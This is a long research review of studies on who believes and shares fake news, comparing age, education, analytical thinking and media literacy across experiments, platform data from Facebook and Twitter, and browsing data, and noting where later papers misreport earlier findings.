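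The difference does not arise simply because older people post more links of every kind. Controlling for the number of links lowered the main coefficient only from 2.052 to 1.900, and age did not predict how much ordinary hard news people shared. A bigger concern is that more than half of the Facebook users in the survey are missing from the analysis, mostly because they did not give access to their profiles. Those who did were similar in age to the rest but somewhat more interested in politics. Like the experiments on judging news, the study cannot separate the effect of being old from that of being born before about 1950.

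### Twitter in 2016 and 2020

On Twitter, age predicted exposure to fake news more clearly than it predicted sharing. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched 16,442 accounts to voter registration records, which gave each person's age. They estimated exposure from a sample of tweets by the accounts each person followed. Their list of 300 fake news sites ranged from sites that published almost entirely fabricated stories to sites with doubtful editorial standards.

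Older people had a larger proportion of fake news in their feeds in all five political groups, from the extreme left to the extreme right. Age and the amount of political news in a person's feed were the strongest predictors of that proportion. Older people were also more likely to share at least one link to a fake news site, but Grinberg and colleagues call this effect small. In their model of sharing, they controlled for how much fake news people had in their feeds, which Guess and colleagues could not do on Facebook.

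Sharing was even more concentrated on Twitter than on Facebook. About 16 accounts, 0.1% of the total, posted 80% of the links to fake news sites. Grinberg and colleagues excluded the most extreme accounts from their analysis of age, so the age differences they found do not depend on a few prolific users.

*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) followed 664,391 registered voters during the 2020 US election and found that 2,107 of them (0.3%) posted 80% of the links to fake news sites. These "supersharers" were 58 years old on average, 17 years older than the panel average and five years older than more ordinary sharers of fake news. Of the supersharers, 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans.

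The average supersharer posted 2.8 links to fake news sites a day. Grinberg and colleagues had suspected that many of the heaviest sharers in 2016 used software to post automatically, but Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found little sign of this in 2020. About three quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets, apparently made by hand. Supersharers were few, but 5.2% of the voters in the panel followed at least one of them.

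### Visits to untrustworthy websites

Browsing records show whether people visit fake news sites, even if they share nothing from them. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election* (Moore, Dahlke and Hancock, 2023) analysed the browsing of 1,151 American adults and compared the results with an earlier study of 2016. The proportion of Americans who visited at least one untrustworthy site fell from 44.3% in 2016 to 26.2% in 2020, even though the 2020 study used a list of untrustworthy sites more than three times as long and included browsing on phones.

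| | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| People 65 and over who visited an untrustworthy site | 56.2% | 37.4% |
| Their likelihood of a visit, compared with people under 30 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |

The ratio was larger in 2020 because the proportion of people who visited such a site fell in both age groups, while the gap between the groups stayed at about 20 percentage points. The figures imply that about 35% of people under 30 visited such a site in 2016 and about 18% in 2020. The larger ratio therefore does not mean that older people's behaviour had got worse.

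The decline continued in 2024. At a conference in June 2026, Ross Dahlke presented browsing data from about 1,100 people around the 2024 election. Only about 16% visited an untrustworthy site, according to *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (Bruns, 2026). Older people were still more likely to do so, but younger people's exposure had risen relative to theirs. Facebook led to about 16% of such visits in 2016 but only 3% in 2024. Visits to a separate list of problematic sites with AI-generated content were rare but had increased since 2020.

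The age pattern is similar but weaker for low-credibility health content. In *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited*, Lyons, King and colleagues (2026) studied websites and YouTube using data from 1,059 Americans. They found that exposure was limited and that older adults accounted for much of it. In MedBound Times' *Online Exposure to Medical Misinformation Concentrated Among Older Adults*, Lyons says that "the age effect is way bigger for politics".

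These studies are stronger evidence about Americans over 65 and political news than about older people in general. They also show that most older people share no fake news. On Facebook in 2016, nearly nine in ten people over 65 posted nothing from the main list of fake news sites.

### Why people who judge well might share more

The contradiction may come from comparing different people. The older volunteers in headline experiments may be unusually skilled, while the Facebook and Twitter records cover more ordinary users. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler linked respondents' survey answers to their browsing records and found that older respondents visited dubious sites more often than younger ones, although they were no worse at telling true headlines from false ones. However, the study compared judging headlines with visiting sites, not with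 sharing false news.

#### Different feeds

Someone who sees more false news has more chances to share it. Suppose a 70-year-old sees 40 false stories in a month and shares 5% of them, while a 25-year-old sees 10 and shares 10%. The older person shares two stories and the younger person shares one, even though the older person is more selective.

The Twitter data fit this explanation well. Older people had more fake news in their feeds, and age had only a small effect on sharing once the analysis controlled for this. The Facebook researchers could not see people's feeds, so exposure could explain some or even most of the age difference they found in sharing.

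But feeds partly reflect what people choose to follow. Moore and colleagues found that people with more knowledge of politics or interest in it were more likely to visit untrustworthy sites. In headline experiments, knowledge and interest seem to help older people recognise false stories. Following politics closely may therefore improve people's judgement but also expose them to more false news. This cannot be the full explanation, because people aged 65 and over were still more likely to visit untrustworthy sites when Moore and colleagues held knowledge and interest constant.

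It is less clear whether this pattern holds for older people of all political views. Bruns (2026), in *Older Republicans Appear More Discerning on False Information*, reports a talk in which Lyons said that older Republicans drive the link between age and exposure. On Twitter in 2016, however, the link also appeared on the left. Both findings could be right if age matters for everyone but matters most among Republicans, because more of the available fake news is written to please them.

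#### Partisan motives

Older people may share a story because it helps their political side, even if they doubt it. Ramos and Van Boven tested this explanation against the idea that older people are worse at telling true from false, and their results supported the partisan explanation. According to CU Boulder's *Older adults share more political misinformation. Here's why* (2025), older people were more likely to share information that suited their party, whether or not it was true. Both studies were exploratory, so a study designed in advance to test the explanation would be stronger evidence.

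Two other findings are consistent with partisanship driving the age difference. On Twitter, people were generally less likely to share links from sites that leaned towards the other side. Lyons and King's team also found that the age difference was smaller for health than for politics. Lyons suggests that sharing health misinformation does not give people the same feeling of belonging to a team.

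In the talk the Harvard Gazette reported, Lyons said that older adults' political knowledge is more likely to be biased because they are stronger partisans. That knowledge would help them reject a false story about their own party but could make one about the other party seem more plausible.

The Facebook study gives some evidence that partisanship does not fully explain the age difference. People over 65 shared more fake news even when Guess and colleagues held party and self-described ideology constant. But these controls do not directly measure how much people dislike the other party, which may matter more when they decide what to post.

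#### Inattention to accuracy

People may recognise a false story when a researcher asks about it, but not consider whether it is true while scrolling. Sultan and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask what distracts older adults from accuracy enough for them to share false news. Lyons says in *Dubious News and the Aging American* that older adults have relatively high news literacy and tend to be reflective, but that these traits do not reliably predict their real-world behaviour. This is consistent with people often failing to use their skills. The supersharers' constant retweeting is also consistent with inattention, since a retweet takes a second, but it is equally consistent with deliberate campaigning.

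Research in Africa suggests that much sharing of false news is accidental. *Who shares fake news on social media?* describes an experiment in which social media users in six sub-Saharan countries saw an article falsely claiming that a vaccine causes infertility. In the experiment, 13.8% shared it on Facebook, far fewer than said they would. The researchers also asked people how accurate the article was, and classified about two thirds of the sharing as accidental. Some accidental sharers may have been inattentive, while others may have believed the article.

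Inattention can explain the age difference only if it is more common among older people or affects their sharing more, and none of these findings shows either. For now, this explanation has the least evidence. A direct test would be to ask a random half of the older and of the younger participants to rate each story's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. If inattention explains the difference, rating accuracy first should reduce sharing of false stories more among the older participants.

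#### A small minority

A group can judge headlines well on average even if a few of its members share a lot of fake news. Suppose 11 of every 100 older people share fake news and get 50% of headlines right, no better than chance, while the other 89 get 78% right. The group's average would be 75%, about what Sultan and colleagues' model implies for a 57-year-old with no response bias. Headline experiments report the average, so their results would not show that the 11 poor judges did all the sharing.

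Strong evidence shows that a minority does most of the sharing of false news, and that on Twitter in 2020 this minority was older than average. But nobody has shown that its members are bad at telling false news from true. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues say they do not know whether supersharers are political activists, want to mislead others or share false news unintentionally. Researchers could test sharers' judgement by giving a headline task to a large number of people whose sharing records they already have.

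A few extreme users also only partly explain the age differences. On Facebook, people over 65 were nearly four times as likely as the youngest group to share at least one false news article, a comparison that counts each person once, however many articles they posted. Even more people contribute to the difference in website visits, as over a third of people aged 65 and over visited an untrustworthy site in 2020. Extreme users therefore help explain how much older people share more than why more of them encounter false news.

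#### Different kinds of false news

Unlike most headline experiments, studies of online behaviour usually count every article from a listed site as false news, whether or not fact-checkers have found it false. Lyons and colleagues point out that many such sites also publish hyperpartisan stories, so some of what looks like poor judgement in older people's browsing records may be a taste for slanted news. This applies less to the Facebook study, since Guess and colleagues removed hard news sites from their lists. They also report that their main results held when they counted only the articles that fact-checkers had debunked.

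Experiments also often use equal numbers of headlines favouring each party, whereas more of the false news in circulation favours the right. In the talk that Bruns reports, Lyons argued that some older people who appear discerning are Republicans who strongly reject false stories that favour Democrats. These readers would do well on half of the false headlines in a balanced test, but online they would mainly see false stories that favour Republicans, which they find convincing. Sultan and colleagues still found that older people did better after accounting for whether each headline suited the reader's politics, so this is probably not the main reason for their advantage in experiments.

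Different feeds and partisan motives are the best-supported explanations, and they probably reinforce each other. People who care strongly about their party follow sources that support it, so they see more false stories they want to share.

### How the Facebook finding changed in citation

Later papers have cited the Facebook study for things it did not find. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, which tested readers on machine-written news about South Africa, states that Guess and colleagues "found that detection ability varies with age, education, and media literacy". Each part of this is wrong:

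- **Detection ability:** The study recorded which links people posted. It did not test whether they could recognise false news, and Guess and colleagues say they had no measure of whether people knew that what they shared was fake.
- **Age:** The study found a difference in sharing, which can exist without any difference in detection.
- **Education:** The coefficient was −0.091 with a standard error of 0.081, too small to distinguish from no effect. Guess and colleagues say that education had nothing close to a robust effect even on sharing.
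- **Media literacy:** The study did not measure it. Guess and colleagues suggested low digital media literacy as one possible reason for the age difference and declining memory as another, and called for research on both.

Schlippe and colleagues also cite the study to support two claims it did not test: that readers struggle to spot errors about unfamiliar cultures, and that people are biased towards accepting news as true.

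Some later papers also report the study's main figure differently. The study estimated that, after adjusting for other traits, people over 65 shared nearly seven times *as many* fake news articles as the youngest group. Moore and colleagues write that they were seven times *more likely to share* fake news, and *Impact of Social Media on Health-Related Outcomes Among Older Adults in Singapore* makes a similar claim. In the unadjusted figures, people over 65 were 3.8 times as likely as the youngest group to share any fake news (11.3% compared with 3%). The larger number partly reflects how many articles each sharer posted.

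Craig and Vijaykumar also write "seven times more likely", and add that lower digital media literacy and memory decline explain the finding. Guess and colleagues had only suggested these as possible explanations to investigate. A reader who relied on these later papers might conclude that researchers had already shown that older people are poor at detecting fake news because they lack media literacy. A library might then teach its older visitors to spot false headlines, though many already can and those who share the most may have other reasons for sharing.

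## Education

People with more schooling are often better at telling true news from false, but it is unclear how much of the difference their schooling causes. The largest pooled analysis found almost no difference by education among people with equal scores for analytical thinking. Two studies that did not adjust for analytical thinking found that better-educated people did clearly better.

### Two large studies that disagree

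Sultan and colleagues predicted that people with more education would be better at telling true news from false. After pooling 31 American experiments, they estimated the effect at 0.07 (95% credible interval 0.00 to 0.13) and concluded that education had no credible effect.

The 0.07 is the difference between people two standard deviations apart in schooling. The researchers sorted everyone into three levels (secondary school, undergraduate degree and graduate degree), and two standard deviations span between one and two levels. For readers with no response bias, a difference of 0.07 amounts to about one percentage point of accuracy. Even the top of the interval, 0.13, would be only about two points.

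More educated people were also slightly more likely to call headlines true, with an estimate of 0.10. Together, the two estimates imply that the more educated reader would correctly accept 74% of true headlines and reject 72% of false ones, compared with 69% and 74% for the less educated reader. A study that used only false headlines would therefore find that education made people very slightly worse at identifying them.

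The Max Planck Society told the public that more educated people are "just as likely to fall for misinformation" as others. This fairly summarizes how more and less educated people judged false headlines in the pooled data, but it omits their difference on true headlines and the adjustment for analytical thinking, which may matter a great deal.

Kyrychenko and colleagues' study of online volunteers found a clear advantage for the better educated. ASIS International gives the average scores on the 20-headline MIST:

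| Education | Average score out of 20 |
|---|---|
| High school at most | 16.35 |
| Time at university but no degree | 17.04 |
| First degree (bachelor's) | 17.59 |
| Postgraduate or professional qualification | 17.92 |

The top and bottom groups differ by 1.57 headlines, or about eight percentage points, slightly more than the largest gap between generations in the same study. These are simple averages, and some of the youngest volunteers were too young to have finished a degree, so part of the gap may reflect age. But Dolan describes education as a strong predictor in the researchers' statistical model, which also included generation, gender and politics.

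### Evidence from smaller studies

*Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* supports the volunteer study. Its 500 American participants each judged 140 headlines, far more than in most experiments, so their individual scores were unusually precise. Education correlated with discernment at 0.25. When the researchers held party, age and gender constant, its standardised coefficient was 0.19.

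On the pooled analysis's scale, that coefficient is a difference in discernment of about 0.24, or about three percentage points of accuracy. This is more than three times the pooled estimate and well above the top of its interval. There was no sign in the study that education made people more inclined to answer "true", although 500 people may be too few to detect a tendency as small as 0.10.

Results from outside the United States are mixed. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* analysed survey answers from more than 4,700 people in Ireland, Mexico, Spain, the UK and the US. In the pooled data, more educated people were slightly more susceptible, with a coefficient of 0.04, compared with −0.21 for age in the same model. Education made no significant difference in any single country.

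That study measured susceptibility to misinformation, not discernment, so the result could mean that better-educated people are slightly more willing to accept claims in general. A coefficient this small could also have many other causes.

### Why the results differ

Three levels are a crude measure of schooling. The lowest level combines people who dropped out of school with people who finished. Four of the 31 experiments did not record education, so the researchers gave those participants the average. Such crude measurement tends to make real differences look smaller.

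But it can't explain the whole disagreement. If Kyrychenko and colleagues had merged their two lowest education groups, the combined group would have averaged at most 17.04. People with graduate degrees would still have scored at least 0.88 headlines higher, or more than four percentage points.

The way the volunteers were recruited could have made the education gap look smaller or larger than it is. Only 5,583 of the 66,242 had a high school education or less, and people who left school at 16 and then sought out a misinformation test are probably more interested in news than most early leavers, which would make the gap too small. The test was also available only in English, and in countries where English is a second language, people with more schooling probably read it better, which would make the gap too large. Language is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, since Dolan reports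 that the study's patterns generally held among American volunteers alone.

The most important difference is probably which other traits the researchers held constant. Sultan and colleagues' pooled analysis held party, age, gender and analytical thinking constant. The study with 140 headlines did the same for all but analytical thinking, and published accounts of the volunteer study mention no reasoning test.

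### Holding analytical thinking constant

Whether this adjustment is right depends on why educated people tend to think more analytically.

If schooling improves analytical thinking, the adjustment hides part of what schooling does, as in the earlier example of graduates and non-graduates.

But suppose school doesn't change how people think, and analytical teenagers find it easier and stay longer. They would have judged headlines just as well if they had left at 16. In this case the estimate adjusted for analytical thinking is better, because without the adjustment, an ability that pupils already had would be counted as an effect of schooling.

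Without the adjustment for analytical thinking, the education estimate would be roughly 0.07 + 0.66 × r, assuming a simple linear model with both traits on the same scale. Here 0.66 is Sultan and colleagues' estimate for analytical thinking, and r is the correlation between schooling and analytical thinking. The table uses illustrative values of r, not measured ones.

| Correlation between schooling and analytical thinking | Education estimate without the adjustment | Difference in accuracy |
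|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 1 percentage point |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 2 points |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 3 points |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 4 points |

A modest correlation would therefore be enough to turn almost no difference into one like the 0.24 in the study with 140 headlines. So the adjustment plausibly explains most of the disagreement between those two studies, though they also used different headlines and recruited people differently.

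The true figures are probably somewhat lower than those in the table. Eight of the 31 experiments had no scores for analytical thinking, so Sultan and colleagues gave everyone in them the average score. The model therefore can't adjust for analytical thinking in those experiments, and the 0.07 combines adjusted and unadjusted comparisons.

The pooled data are public, so other researchers could refit the model without analytical thinking as a predictor and see how much the education estimate changes. This would not show which estimate is right, because under both explanations educated people would think more analytically and judge news better, and the experiments measured schooling, thinking and judgement only once, in adults who had mostly finished their education.

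The pooled result is weak evidence against schools because the model adjusts for analytical thinking. Sultan and colleagues write that the result raises concerns about whether current education is adequate, since schools are supposed to teach critical thinking. But if schools do teach it, and it helps people judge news, that benefit would appear in the model under analytical thinking and not in the small estimate for education.

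### Thinking, knowledge and confidence

Analytical thinking predicts discernment much better than years of schooling do. Sultan and colleagues' estimate of 0.66 for analytical thinking corresponds to a difference of about 11 percentage points in accuracy between people two standard deviations apart on that trait. More analytical people were also more inclined to call headlines false, whereas more educated people were more inclined to call them true.

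In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) examined a wider set of 15 traits, including the five main dimensions of personality, self-esteem, narcissism and intellectual humility. In the first study, 274 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, judged 80 political headlines. In the second, 222 people, mostly British, judged 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Just over half of these participants viewed the vaccines favourably, and the rest viewed them unfavourably.

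Only four of the 15 traits reliably predicted discernment in both studies:

| Trait | Correlation with discernment, political headlines | Correlation with discernment, vaccine statements |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical thinking (Cognitive Reflection Test) | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Finding meaningless sentences profound | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| Readiness to suspect secret plots | −0.14 | −0.48 |

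Further analysis suggested that these links largely came from a single underlying trait, a general tendency to be reflective and open-minded. Narcissism was also linked to worse discernment in both studies, but in the second the link was no longer significant once Hubeny and colleagues controlled for attitudes to the vaccines.

People's belief in false headlines depended not only on discernment but also on their overall readiness to answer "true" and their bias towards their own side. None of the 15 traits reliably predicted either of the last two. People with a stronger need to belong showed slightly less bias towards their own side in both studies, but this link was no longer significant once the researchers held party or attitudes to the vaccines constant. With samples of this size, the researchers could easily have missed weak links. Of the 301 people who completed the second study, they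 also excluded 72 for missing an instruction in a long paragraph, which probably removed some of the least careful readers.

Hubeny and colleagues recorded education but did not include it among the 15 traits, so their results don't show whether it matters. About 64% of the American participants had some kind of college degree, and reasoning habits varied enough to predict discernment even in this fairly well-educated sample.

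Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026) found similar results in Italy. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, they asked 3,025 people, chosen to represent the country's population, to judge six headlines each about vaccination, climate change or the war in Ukraine. People who enjoyed thinking hard were better at telling real headlines from fake ones. Enjoying hard thinking is different from getting trick questions right, but both describe how people approach a problem, and people can do either without a degree.

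Researchers disagree about whether analytical thinking or politics matters more. In the pooled experiments, analytical thinking mattered more than party affiliation. Roozenbeek and colleagues, however, concluded that myside bias and partisanship explained susceptibility better than analytical thinking did.

Analytical people are no less partisan than others when they judge headlines. In the pooled data, people more readily believed headlines that suited their party, with an estimate of 0.29. The model implies an estimate of about 0.37 for someone one standard deviation above average in analytical thinking and 0.21 for someone one standard deviation below. Sultan and colleagues advise caution about this difference because it is small and other large studies have not found it. Hubeny and colleagues found no reliable link between analytical thinking and this partisan bias.

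#### Knowledge

Schooling could also help by teaching people relevant knowledge. In *The psychology of fake news*, Pennycook and Rand link poor discernment to a lack of both careful reasoning and relevant knowledge. Someone who knows how long a senator's term is may notice, without much reasoning, that a headline about a senator's sudden re-election makes no sense.

There is some evidence that schooling increases this kind of knowledge. In *Education and Political Engagement*, Le and Nguyen (2019) used changes in compulsory schooling across 39 countries and found that more education increased people's political interest and knowledge. They also note that researchers still debate whether education causes political engagement.

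Sultan and colleagues did not hold knowledge constant, so their figure of 0.07 should include any benefit from it. This suggests the general knowledge people gain from extra schooling does little to help them judge headlines, unless something else cancels out the benefit. One possible reason is that readers have little chance to use what they learned at school when a fake story is about a new subject.

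#### Confidence

In a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, better-educated people tended to be more confident that they could spot false news, but people's confidence was unrelated to how well they did so. The study tested 40,765 people on five continents with Truth Quest, an online game that imitates a social media site. On average, they identified 60% of the content correctly.

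More confident people did score higher in the volunteer study. But even there, Dolan reports that people with degrees were slightly worse at estimating their own ability than people with a high school education or less.

The study with 140 headlines found no such difference. Participants rated how sure they were after each headline, and their confidence predicted well whether that answer was right at every level of education. Participants in the other two studies judged their ability in general. A lawyer may sense that she is guessing about one headline and still believe that she is hard to fool overall. If so, education may affect how people see themselves more than how much they doubt a specific story. Outside experiments, nobody asks readers how sure they are, and someone who feels hard to fool may not bother to check.

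### Official-looking websites

Highly educated people can also misjudge the source of a story. Sultan and colleagues cite research in which students and even professors were swayed by objective-sounding language and by official-looking logos and web addresses.

Most headline experiments would not detect this weakness, because participants can't open the site or look up who runs it. In the pooled experiments, people's discernment was 0.44 higher when a headline came with its source, so they use this information and usually benefit from it. But the benefit depends on the source being what it seems. A lobbying group can give its website a scholarly name and footnotes, and readers who have spent years learning to trust scholarly publications may find that especially convincing.

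This last point is speculation. Research on students and professors shows that educated people can still be misled by such websites. To find out whether education helps, harms or makes no difference, researchers would need to test people who left school early on the same websites.

### Whether schooling itself makes a difference

No study seems to have tested directly whether extra years of schooling improve people's judgement of news. Such a test would have to compare people whose schooling differs for reasons unrelated to their ability or background.

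Changes in school-leaving laws provide one way to find the effects of education. If a country raises its leaving age from 15 to 16, pupils born just after the cut-off date have to stay another year, while those born just before it can still leave at 15. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the extra schooling.

*Compulsory Schooling Laws and Formation of Beliefs* used this method with European survey data. The extra schooling made people less likely to believe in lucky charms or to take horoscopes into account in daily life. This is the closest available evidence, and it suggests that school can make people less willing to accept unfounded claims. But judging news also requires accepting true claims, which questions about horoscopes and lucky charms don't test.

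These laws also affect only people who would otherwise have left school at the minimum age. Studies of them measure the effect of another year of secondary school, whereas much of the research on news compares people with and without university degrees.

Twin studies can also help separate the effect of schooling from that of family background. Identical twins share their genes and usually their upbringing, so if the twin with more schooling differs from the other, family background is an unlikely cause. Eftedal, Kleppesto and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to 1,264 identical and fraternal Norwegian twins in *The relationship between educational attainment and Right-Wing Authoritarianism*. Right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for obedience to leaders and for traditional norms, is less common among educated people. Petrova (2026), in *How a twin study untangled the surprising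 roots of authoritarian political beliefs*, reports that genes and family background explained most of this link, although part of it may come directly from schooling.

The proportions found for authoritarianism may not apply to judging news, but the study shows how misleading a simple comparison of education groups can be. Children who grow up with newspapers in the house and parents who argue about politics may both stay in education longer and become better judges of news. Some of the influence of that upbringing would remain in the comparison whether or not researchers held analytical thinking constant.

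A library that wants to know who needs help can use a simple comparison of people with more and less schooling, which suggests that those with less make somewhat more mistakes. But a government that hopes to reduce belief in false news by keeping teenagers in school longer needs evidence that extra schooling has that effect, and no such evidence exists for news.

What schools teach may matter as well as how long pupils stay. EconPol's *Do School Curricula Matter to Students in the Long Run?* describes research on American reforms that changed how thoroughly schools covered evolution, without adding years of school. Pupils who were taught more about evolution knew more about it by the end of high school and were more likely to believe in it as adults.

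## Media literacy as a measured trait

Years of schooling are only a rough guide to what people know about news and the internet, so some researchers test that knowledge directly. People who score well are usually better at telling true news from false. People's ratings of their own skill predict this ability less well, and there is little evidence that more media-literate people choose better news to share.

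### Four kinds of literacy

Researchers use at least four overlapping terms and don't agree on how to define them. The definitions below draw on Alabri's review *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation* (2026) and on *‘Fake News’ (and) Literacy* (2018), a report of a conference talk. The sample questions are adapted from a test in *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (Qian, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

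| Literacy | What it means | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media literacy | Understanding how media messages are made and evaluating them critically | Plants contain no cholesterol. How would you describe an advert saying that one brand of sunflower oil is cholesterol-free? | Misleading, since no plant oil contains any |
| News literacy | Understanding how news is produced and judging its credibility and origin | Who usually writes a press release? | A spokesperson for an organisation |
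| Information literacy | Finding information and recognising which of it is reliable | Which helps least in judging credibility: the author's authority, the author's point of view, the date or the design? | The design |
| Digital literacy | Using the internet and digital devices | True or false: a reverse image search flips a picture horizontally. | False (it looks for the picture elsewhere online) |

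The boundaries are blurred. Qian and colleagues put the questions about the advert, the press release and credibility into a single category.

Someone can be high in one of these literacies and low in another. Suppose Joan, a retired newspaper editor, sees a photo of a flooded airport on Facebook, with a caption saying the flood happened last night. Her news literacy is high, so she notices that the post names no photographer or news agency, and she doubts it. But her digital literacy is low. She doesn't know that a reverse image search could lead her to the same photo in a story from years ago, and she assumes that editors at Facebook choose what appears in her feed.

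Such mixtures seem to be common. In *Digital literacy is associated with more discerning accuracy judgments* (2021), Sirlin, Epstein and colleagues surveyed 1,341 Americans who used Facebook or Twitter. Respondents' familiarity with the internet correlated at only 0.10 with their knowledge of how news is produced.

### Which literacies go with better judgement

*Does media literacy help identification of fake news?* (2021), a much-cited paper by Jones-Jang, Mortensen and Liu, compares all four literacies. They showed fake news stories to a demographically representative group of American adults. People with more information literacy were more likely to identify the fake stories, while media, news and digital literacy made no significant difference.

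This doesn't necessarily mean that information literacy matters most. According to the report of the talk, it was also the only one of the four literacies that the researchers measured with a knowledge test. Participants rated themselves on the others, for example by saying how well they knew various internet terms as a measure of digital literacy. Jones-Jang and colleagues question the use of such self-ratings. They also measured how well people identified fake stories, which people can do well by doubting most news.

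Sirlin and colleagues used true headlines as well as false ones, and found that digital literacy did matter. They measured it by asking participants to rate their comfort with technology and their familiarity with terms such as "phishing" and "cache", and by asking how Facebook decides which stories to show people (the correct answer was that a computer analyses what might interest them). A ten-question quiz measured knowledge of how news is produced, and three trick questions measured analytical thinking.

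The headlines were about COVID-19 or politics. A random half of the participants said whether each headline was accurate, and the other half said whether they would consider sharing it. The table gives the difference in discernment, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation difference in each trait. The researchers held age, gender, race, education and party constant.

| Trait | Discernment when judging accuracy | Discernment when choosing what to share |
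|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how news is produced | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Understanding Facebook's feed | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Familiarity with the internet | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Analytical thinking | 0.21 | −0.02 |

All the links with accuracy are statistically significant, and none of the links with sharing are. Both measures of digital literacy still predicted accuracy in a model that included all four traits.

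The result for familiarity shows that self-ratings can be useful, which is surprising because much the same kind of self-rating predicted nothing in the earlier study. The added statements about technology, such as one about having trouble finding saved files, may have helped, as may the use of true headlines.

The results for sharing fit the disconnect between judgement and sharing seen among older people. Participants said they would share 40.3% of the true headlines and 36.4% of the false ones, so they barely favoured the true ones. A weak link between digital literacy and sharing remains possible, since the 95% interval for internet familiarity runs from −0.01 to 0.15. But even its upper end is slightly below the lower end of the interval for judging accuracy.

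Knowledge of how news is produced was a partial exception. Among people who knew more about news, a larger proportion of the headlines they chose to share were true (coefficient 0.15). These were hypothetical choices in a survey, so they may not match what the same people post. Alabri's review describes a similar pattern in another study, where news literacy improved discernment but didn't consistently reduce sharing.

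Alabri also describes a possible drawback of media literacy. In a survey of 693 Chinese adults, people with higher media literacy judged the credibility of health information better, but they also relied more on false information after seeing a valid correction. This was a single survey taken at one point in time, so it is only weak evidence that skilled readers may hold on to their first judgement too firmly.

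### Self-ratings and tests in the same study

Qian and colleagues measured media literacy by both self-rating and test in 501 Americans and 498 Singaporeans. Participants rated themselves on 18 items, using a five-point scale, and answered 16 questions with right and wrong answers. They then judged 16 news posts as real or fake, including headlines from the Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST) and photographs with misleading captions. On average, they judged 10.25 of the posts correctly.

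At first sight, the two measures predicted these scores about equally well. The coefficient was 0.306 for self-ratings and 0.336 for the test. But the first is for one point on a five-point scale, where people differ little, and the second is for one more correct answer out of 16, where they differ a lot. Multiplying each coefficient by the measure's standard deviation makes them comparable:

| Measure | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Extra posts judged correctly per standard deviation |
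|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated literacy | 0.306 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Tested literacy | 0.336 | 3.11 | 1.0 |

The test was therefore about five times as strong a predictor as self-ratings. Each estimate controls for the other measure, age and gender, so self-ratings would probably be somewhat stronger predictors on their own.

Qian and colleagues' results also suggest that Jones-Jang and colleagues' finding was due in large part to testing. When both kinds of knowledge were tested, digital knowledge and knowledge of news and information predicted judgement equally well. An extra correct answer on either was associated with about 0.3 more posts judged correctly.

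Only one of the four self-rated parts predicted judgement. It covered checking habits, such as looking for more information before believing something in the news. People's ratings of their technical skill and their understanding of journalism did not predict judgement.

In *Development and validation of the Misinformation Susceptibility Self-Report (MiSS)*, people's answers to a newer 15-item questionnaire correlated at 0.52 to 0.64 with their performance on the MIST and on tests of political and health claims, which is high for a self-report. But the researchers designed the questionnaire to predict such performance, and it measures attitudes and behaviours related to susceptibility, so it is not a general measure of literacy.

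Self-ratings were more useful for predicting how well people find facts online. Qian and colleagues asked participants to look up three obscure facts, such as who was prime minister of Croatia. People one standard deviation higher on self-rated literacy found about 5% more answers, compared with about 7% for tested literacy. People may know fairly well whether they can find things online because a search usually either works or fails, whereas someone who believes a false headline may never find out it was false.

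In the same study, people who regularly used more social media platforms rated their literacy higher but did worse on the test.

### Why two large studies disagree about confidence

Confidence was unrelated to performance in the OECD's Truth Quest survey, but more confident people did better in Kyrychenko and colleagues' volunteer study. The two studies differed in whom they tested, what they asked and how they compared people.

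Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy (2024) describe the OECD study in *The OECD Truth Quest Survey*. A polling company recruited about 1,500 to 2,050 people in each of 21 countries from online panels. It used quotas and weights to match each country's population on traits such as age, gender and education. Each person judged 28 claims about health, the environment or international affairs, drawn from a pool of 66. Of the 66 claims, 18 were true, and the others included fabrications, facts taken out of context, propaganda and satire. A language model wrote 12 of the 66.

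Average scores ranged from 54% in Brazil to 66% in Finland. Before seeing any claims, people said how confident they were that they could recognise false and misleading content online. Those who were very or somewhat confident scored 61%, and the rest scored 60%. The pattern was similar in all 21 countries.

In the volunteer study, people rated their ability to tell real news from fake on a five-point scale from "very poor" to "very good". Dolan reports that those who chose "very good" scored highest on the MIST and those who chose "very poor" scored lowest.

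The two results may be closer than they seem. With over 66,000 volunteers, even a very weak link would be statistically significant. The OECD researchers merged four levels of confidence into two, which could hide a difference between the most and least confident people. They also report that the one-percentage-point gap was not statistically significant. With over 40,000 people each judging 28 claims, a gap of that size could still be real, but it would be too small to be of practical use.

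The wording of the questions probably matters too. The OECD asked only about recognising false content, but its score also counted true claims, which people judged correctly 56% of the time. Someone who doubts almost everything could be rightly confident about catching false claims and still score poorly. The volunteers, by contrast, rated their ability to tell real news from fake, which is what the MIST measures.

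The tests also required different things. The OECD researchers removed claims about widely known or controversial subjects, such as COVID-19, so following the news probably helped less. Many of the false headlines in the MIST resemble conspiracy theories, and people who know they can recognise this style have good reason to be confident. The MIST volunteers got well over 80% of the headlines right, whereas OECD participants scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

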